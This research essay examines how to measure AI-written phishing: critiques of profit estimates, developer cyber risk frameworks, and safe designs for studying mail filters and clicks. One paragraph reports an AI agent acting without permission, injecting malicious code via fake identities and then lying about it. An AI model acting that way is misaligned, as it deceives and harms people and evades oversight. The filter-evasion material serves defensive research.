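Delivery has a much larger effect once the attacker has to pay to develop the tool. The researchers estimate that development takes 260 hours and costs $16,120. At the middle conversion rate and the Russian wage, they calculate that an attacker needs 10,213 targets to recover that money, assuming no losses beyond those in the experiment.

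| Pass rate | Targets needed to recover the development cost |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 10,200 |
| 50% | About 22,400 |
| 20% | About 79,500 |
| 10% | About 524,000 |

An attacker who needs half a million targets has to send in bulk, which tends to lower the pass rate further. The pass rate therefore depends partly on the size of the campaign, although the table treats the two as independent. This is less of a problem for criminals who can copy or buy an existing tool.

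The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable is particularly fragile. It probably comes from the only scenario in the paper where the human experts make a profit, which combines the highest conversion rate with the Russian wage. Their profit there is about $6 per hour of labour, compared with $339 for the AI, a ratio of about 55. The profits per email are much closer, at $3.08 for the experts and $5.64 for the AI, a ratio of only 1.8.

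If a filter stopped 40% of both writers' emails, the hourly ratio would rise to about 130, but only because the experts' profit would be close to zero. If it stopped more than about 53%, the experts would lose money and the ratio would be meaningless. The AI would earn less in both cases, so a higher ratio would not mean a more dangerous attack.

The model also counts 30 minutes of expert labour for every human-written email, but all 24 people in the expert group received the same one. That works out to 75 seconds per recipient, and at the Russian wage the human email then costs slightly less than the AI's. Heiding and colleagues reasonably argue that a single email would not suit a large and varied audience. But their model combines the click rate of a shared email with the cost of writing a separate one for each person. AI probably does make personalised phishing much cheaper, but the experiment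 doesn't support a figure as specific as 50.

### Phishing trials in AI risk assessments

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would require extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of leading developers, finds that most of the frameworks' thresholds for cyberattacks concern the ability to give people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks or to carry out a whole attack without human involvement. The Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant".

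Several of these thresholds refer to defences. In the Forum's list, one of Meta's is the automated compromise of a company network that follows best practice, with up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. A phishing trial that switches off the mail filter and ends at a click is very weak evidence about whether a model meets that threshold. Another of Meta's thresholds is widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams". Persuasion experiments are more relevant here, but they would still need to be combined with evidence about delivery and how often victims lose money.

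It also matters whom the AI is supposed to help. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes between high-skill and low-skill attackers. The main click experiments compare AI with experts, such as a communications professional or a phishing researcher, so they show whether AI can replace skilled labour. None of them has novices run a campaign with and without AI, which would directly test a threshold about low-skill attackers.

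The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to set out each step of an attack, state their assumptions about the attacker's tools and skills, and identify the steps that hold attackers back. For phishing, this would mean asking whether persuasion is one of those steps. If most of an attacker's emails never reach an inbox, better writing that doesn't improve delivery can add few victims. An attacker with a trusted account could gain much more from better writing.

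Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) develop this approach for Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, including attempts to write more persuasive business fraud emails, and chose phishing as one of seven typical kinds of attack. They propose finding the steps of an attack that require the most time, skill and effort, and measuring how far AI reduces those requirements. They recommend that tests include realistic security controls and, where relevant, active defences.

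This approach would be a good basis for judging phishing, but the paper's tests don't apply it to email. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of 50 technical challenges that required it to find a hidden piece of text. The techniques listed under "delivery" are technical, such as attacks through vulnerable websites, and don't include getting past an email filter. The paper reports no trial in which people received a lure. Its suggestion that AI could make targeted phishing cheaper and more successful is plausible, but the challenges are not evidence for it.

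Later tests of Meta's Muse Spark also focused on technical skills. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers cybersecurity as a catastrophic risk. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes outside testing in which the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but could not complete full attack scenarios. In this context, "end-to-end" means linking technical steps. Heiding and Lermen use it to mean having a model write a lure and then counting clicks, so a risk assessment that cites an "end-to-end" result needs to state where the attack began and ended.

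At least until mid-2025, developers' own reports rarely included experiments that measure what a model adds to people's abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists only one such trial. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without help from its model. Developers may also have tested persuasion without it appearing in the comparison, because a phishing experiment changes what recipients see and might not count as an uplift trial for attackers.

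In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without permission. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Agents Accused of Social Engineering*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. Semafor's *Anthropic OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* adds that the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then lied by calling the code an innocent mistake.

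The maintainer caught the attempt, so the case includes a working defence, which most click experiments lack. The case is strong evidence that some agents will try social engineering without being told to. But the 10 runs are those in which an agent took any unauthorised action, so they can't be used as a success rate for deception. The agent also approached its target through a software project, where an email filter would not have affected most of what it did.

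## How could a study measure the whole path safely?

A safe study of the whole path first needs consent from the organisation that runs the mail system. Its administrators can see where each message went, limit any exemption to the study's own lures, and stop the experiment if something goes wrong.

The operator's consent doesn't cover everyone a lure might affect. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written emails that mention a recipient's coworkers and shared projects. Instead of sending such emails to real workplaces, they told 180 working adults in the US that the emails were simulated phishing and asked what they would do. The odds that a participant chose to open the link rose by 28% with each step up in personal detail. The researchers acknowledge that this can't show how people behave in a real inbox, but a survey like this could help choose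 lures for a field trial.

With an operator's consent, researchers could use any of four designs. All the trials with people can end at a harmless page that counts form submissions without storing what anyone types. These trials can therefore track an attack up to the point where someone submits a password, but not to a real break-in.

### Crossing author and route

In a two-by-two trial, researchers randomly assign each employee an AI-written or human-written lure, sent either through the normal filter or through an allowlist that bypasses it. Comparing click rates in the two allowlisted groups shows the AI's advantage once emails reach the inbox. The same comparison in the two filtered groups, using clicks per email sent, shows its advantage with the defences on. Researchers can then compare the two results to see how much the filter changes that advantage, without multiplying averages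 from separate experiments.

A large employer could run such a trial. Lain and colleagues crossed three warning settings with two training settings and two kinds of feedback, which made 12 groups of 1,223 to 1,231 employees. But neither they nor the three teams that sent AI-written lures across whole organisations varied the filter.

The trial assumes that one employee's lure doesn't affect what happens to another's. A filter may learn from the first few messages, and one report may lead the security team to delete everyone's copy. Assigning whole organisations to a route would prevent most of this, but would require many organisations.

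It also assumes that the two routes differ only in filtering. Microsoft's setting for phishing simulations exempts a sending domain and server, not a set of recipients, so email to the filtered groups must come from a server that the administrator has not registered. If the two servers have different reputations, the comparison between routes is slightly inaccurate, but the comparison between AI and human lures within each route is still fair. The setting also turns off link checks when a recipient clicks, so researchers should describe the result as the effect of the whole exemption.

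Half the employees in this trial receive lures that the filter might have stopped, and someone must remember to remove the exemption afterwards because it leaves a gap in the filtering. The half whose mail is filtered face less risk than staff in an ordinary simulation.

### Recording the verdict and delivering the lure anyway

The mail system could instead run its normal checks on every lure, record the verdict, and deliver the lure to the inbox regardless. Researchers would then have both the filter's verdict and the recipient's reaction for each message. They could count the clicked messages that the filter would have passed to find out how many clicks an attacker would have got with the filter on.

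They can only do this if they link verdicts to clicks message by message. The invented results below show why totals are not enough.

| Author | Emails | Filter would have passed | Clicked | Passed and clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 30 |
| Human | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 30 |

The linked records show 30 clicks each for the AI and the human, because the filter would have stopped most of the AI's more tempting lures. Someone who saw only the totals would halve each click count and predict 50 for the AI and 20 for the human.

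A study can link filter verdicts to clicks without identifying anyone. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, every link contained a random 22-character code, but the personnel council did not allow the researchers to connect clicks with people. A mail operator could attach the filter's verdict to a code like this and delete the addresses before handing over the data. Personalised lures can also identify their recipients, so the researchers analysing the clicks should get each lure's category instead of its text.

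This design assumes that the recorded verdict is the one the filter would have acted on. Some exemptions may skip checks altogether, leaving no true verdict to record. Researchers can test the assumption by sending a small group of lures through the normal filter and checking whether the outcomes match the recorded verdicts. Recipients also need to see any warning banner the filter would have added.

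Lain and colleagues came close to this design. When employees reported an email, a second filter analysed it and the company stored the verdict, even for its own simulated emails. But employees reported only about 9% of the simulated emails. The second filter also followed links and used stricter settings than the main one, so its verdicts don't show what the main filter would have done.

Because the override delivers messages that the filter has classified as phishing, it would let real attacks through if it applied to other mail. The operator should therefore restrict it to a fixed list of study messages and set it to expire automatically.

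If the filter can report the verdict it would give in normal use, this is probably the best design for a single organisation. It gives the most information per participant, and every group receives its lures in the same way.

### Test mailboxes that nobody uses

Researchers can measure the filter without involving any recipients by sending lures to mailboxes set up for the purpose. They pair each AI-written lure with a human-written one that has the same topic, request, sender and link. For each mail system tested, they then calculate the ratio of the AI-written lures' pass rate to the human-written lures' pass rate.

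*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* describes a similar experiment from 2017, though without AI. The researchers opened accounts at 35 email services and sent each service 12 messages with forged sender addresses. They shuffled the messages and sent them ten minutes apart, partly so that earlier messages would not affect how a service treated later ones. At least one message reached the inbox at 33 services. The researchers used only their own accounts but treated the services as black boxes. With the operator's cooperation, a study could also learn which check stopped each message.

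Matched pairs also allow a more sensitive analysis. Suppose that both lures pass in 60 of 100 pairs, neither passes in 20, only the human's passes in 15, and only the AI's passes in 5. The pass rates are then 75% for the human's lures and 65% for the AI's. McNemar's test, which Chen and colleagues used to compare verdicts on reworded versions of the same messages, uses only the 20 pairs with different verdicts. If either lure were equally likely to be the one that passed, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time.

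Filters may treat an unused mailbox differently from a real one, because some use information about who normally writes to whom. In the 2017 experiment, one service's filtering decision depended on whether the apparent sender was already among the mailbox's contacts. Researchers can give test mailboxes some ordinary correspondence first, but they can't recreate years of it.

This design is the safest of the four for employees. Its main risk is that attackers could learn from the results which messages get through. It also doesn't measure clicks.

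### A filter test alongside an allowlisted trial

Researchers can cover both stages with the least effort by running a filter test and a separate allowlisted trial with people, then multiplying the pass rates by the click rates. They can use the same trial for many mail systems and repeat only the filter test at each one. The trial carries the usual risks of an allowlisted simulation.

The calculation assumes that, within each category of lure, the more tempting ones pass the filter as often as the rest. It also requires both halves of the study to use the same lures, similar senders and the same filter version, so it can't use results from an old filter test or another team's emails.

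In the second half of the 2017 experiment, the researchers recruited 488 people and sent a phishing email to the 355 whose email accounts did not block the images used to detect opens. But that email was meant to test a security warning and was not one of those sent to the 35 services, so the results of the two halves can't be multiplied together. Czybik and colleagues paired an allowlisted trial with a count of flagged emails, but did not split the count by arm.

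### Keeping the arms comparable

A filter test meant to measure the writing can easily measure the sender instead. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* ranked three factors by how well they separated messages that reached the inbox from those that did not. The sender's profile scored 202 on a chi-square scale, the service's authentication method 153, and the email's content 0.6. This shows that a small difference between the senders could outweigh any difference between the writers. It doesn't show that wording is irrelevant, because three of the four kinds of content were blank apart from a harmless link or attachment.

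The sender also affects how readers judge an email. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, GPT-4o chose who each email claimed to come from. Participants rated emails from a named person who mentioned a coworker higher than emails from a department. Because the model had chosen the senders, the researchers could treat this result only as exploratory. Assigning senders at random avoids this problem.

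The AI and human arms therefore need the same senders and the same kind of link. But if two arms share a sender, complaints about one arm's lures can hurt delivery of the other's and make the arms look more alike than they are. Sending the lures in random order spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it. Researchers can reduce it by using several equivalent senders and randomly assigning them to the arms.

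The AI and human emails have to match in volume too, including the number of copies of each text. If the AI writes 1,000 different emails and the human writes one email for 1,000 people, the filter may catch the human's email because it is repeated.

An attacker might use AI because it can write 1,000 different emails, so a study could leave this difference in. The study would then compare two ways of running a campaign, and should give both arms the same budget of time and money. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, a researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 personalised emails. With the same budget, the AI arm could send far more, and researchers would have to accept that the extra volume might trigger the filter. They need to decide which comparison they want before they send anything.

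If researchers edit lures until they pass the filter, the arms can differ only because some got more attempts. Suppose each draft has an independent 50% chance of passing, whoever wrote it. An arm allowed one attempt per lure would get 50% of its lures through on average, and an arm allowed three would get 87.5% through. Researchers who allow edits should give every arm the same number of attempts and the same feedback, and report the pass rates of both first and final drafts. They should also send participants the edited version, because an edit that gets a lure past the filter may make it less convincing.

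Writing the lures in advance and not editing them is safer. This keeps the comparison simple, and the study doesn't produce a record of how to turn a blocked email into one that passes.

### How many people and how many campaigns

Suppose that 4% of people click on the human's lures and 10% on the AI's, which are roughly the rates that Czybik and colleagues found for generic and personalised lures. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of recipients in each arm is approximately:

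> n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. The formula gives about 280 recipients per arm. Heiding and colleagues had about 25 per arm, which is enough to detect only very large differences.

If the filter blocks half the messages in both arms, the click rates per email sent fall to 2% and 5%, and each arm needs about 585 recipients. If it blocks nine out of ten, each arm needs about 3,000.

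If the filter blocks half the messages, a two-by-two trial needs about 1,730 people, with 280 in each allowlisted group and 585 in each filtered group. A trial that records the filter's verdicts needs about 1,170, because the same people provide the click rates with and without the filter.

These numbers are enough to compare the AI with the human writer on each route, but not to tell whether the filter changes the AI's advantage. Suppose the filter passes 80% of the human's lures and 40% of the AI's, so that the AI's click rate falls from 2.5 times the human's to 1.25 times. A two-by-two trial would need about 1,400 people in each of its four groups to detect that change from clicks alone. Comparing the filter's verdicts directly would take only about 20 messages per arm, provided the verdicts were independent. Recording verdicts is therefore worthwhile even in a trial that has a filtered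 group.

Small samples have already been a problem in related work. In the phishing test in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, the click rate among people who opened the email was almost 12 percentage points lower with a security warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 94 and 86 people opened the two versions. By the formula above, the researchers needed about 280 in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference that large.

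All these figures assume that the filter judges each message separately. If it passes or blocks a whole campaign at once, adding recipients helps much less. The table again uses click rates of 4% and 10% among delivered messages, and assumes each campaign has a 50% chance of passing as a whole.

| Recipients per campaign | Campaigns needed per arm | Recipients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 585 | 585 |
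| 10 | 81 | 810 |
| 100 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 26,000 |

The last two rows are rough estimates, because the formula is less reliable with so few campaigns. But no number of recipients can make up for having only two or three campaigns.

The campaigns must also be independent. Thirty campaigns from one server in one week may share a single sender reputation, and so count as far fewer than 30 independent campaigns. Small campaigns spread over several organisations and months are more informative and put less strain on each mail system.

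### What to report

Readers need the following details to interpret the results:

- The route that the messages took in each arm, including whether they came from inside or outside the organisation.
- Every exemption, with the checks that it switched off and those that stayed on.
- Any edits made to get lures past a filter, with the number of attempts in each arm.
- The number of messages in each arm that researchers sent, that servers accepted, that reached the inbox and that people clicked, plus the number of people who submitted data.
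- The denominator of every published rate.
- The method for identifying scanner clicks, with the number removed from each arm.
- The filter's name, version and main settings, and the dates of the test. Cloud filters change without a visible version number, so the dates may be the best available record.

The counts fit in one small table and let readers calculate any rate they prefer. A study that records the filter's verdicts should also report how many messages in each arm both would have passed the filter and were clicked, because readers can't work this out from the other counts.

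### What to withhold

Some details that help readers judge a study would also help an attacker. A pass rate for each arm reveals little about how to get past a filter. A collection of lures, each labelled with the filter's verdict, is much more dangerous, especially if it includes the failed drafts and the edits that fixed them.

Czybik and colleagues published their prompts but not the code that turns an email address into a personalised phishing email. They share the code only with official security institutions and academic collaborators, on request, after an ethical review and under a confidentiality agreement. Chen and colleagues released their analysis code and detector settings but withheld the phishing messages they had generated to compare rewording methods and language models. They note in their public files what is missing.

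The researchers who tested 63 GPT-4o emails on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo published the emails on Kaggle, a data-sharing website, according to Teesside University. Public examples help others build detectors and check results. If the researchers had also published each provider's verdict on each email, an attacker could have picked out the ones that got past the filters.

Whether to name the filter is a harder decision. Readers need the name to judge whether the results apply to their own organisation, but publishing it alongside a high pass rate exposes a weakness in the product. Researchers can tell the filter's maker first and name the product publicly once the maker has had time to respond. Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, reported the vulnerabilities they found to the email providers concerned and received positive responses from 11, including Gmail,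 Yahoo and iCloud. Improving a filter that misjudges persuasive writing may take longer than fixing a specific technical fault, so the delay needs a fixed end date.

A mail operator or filter maker may also not want an embarrassing result published, so researchers should agree on the terms of publication before the study starts. The terms could let the operator remove details that would help an attacker, but not change or suppress the counts for each arm.
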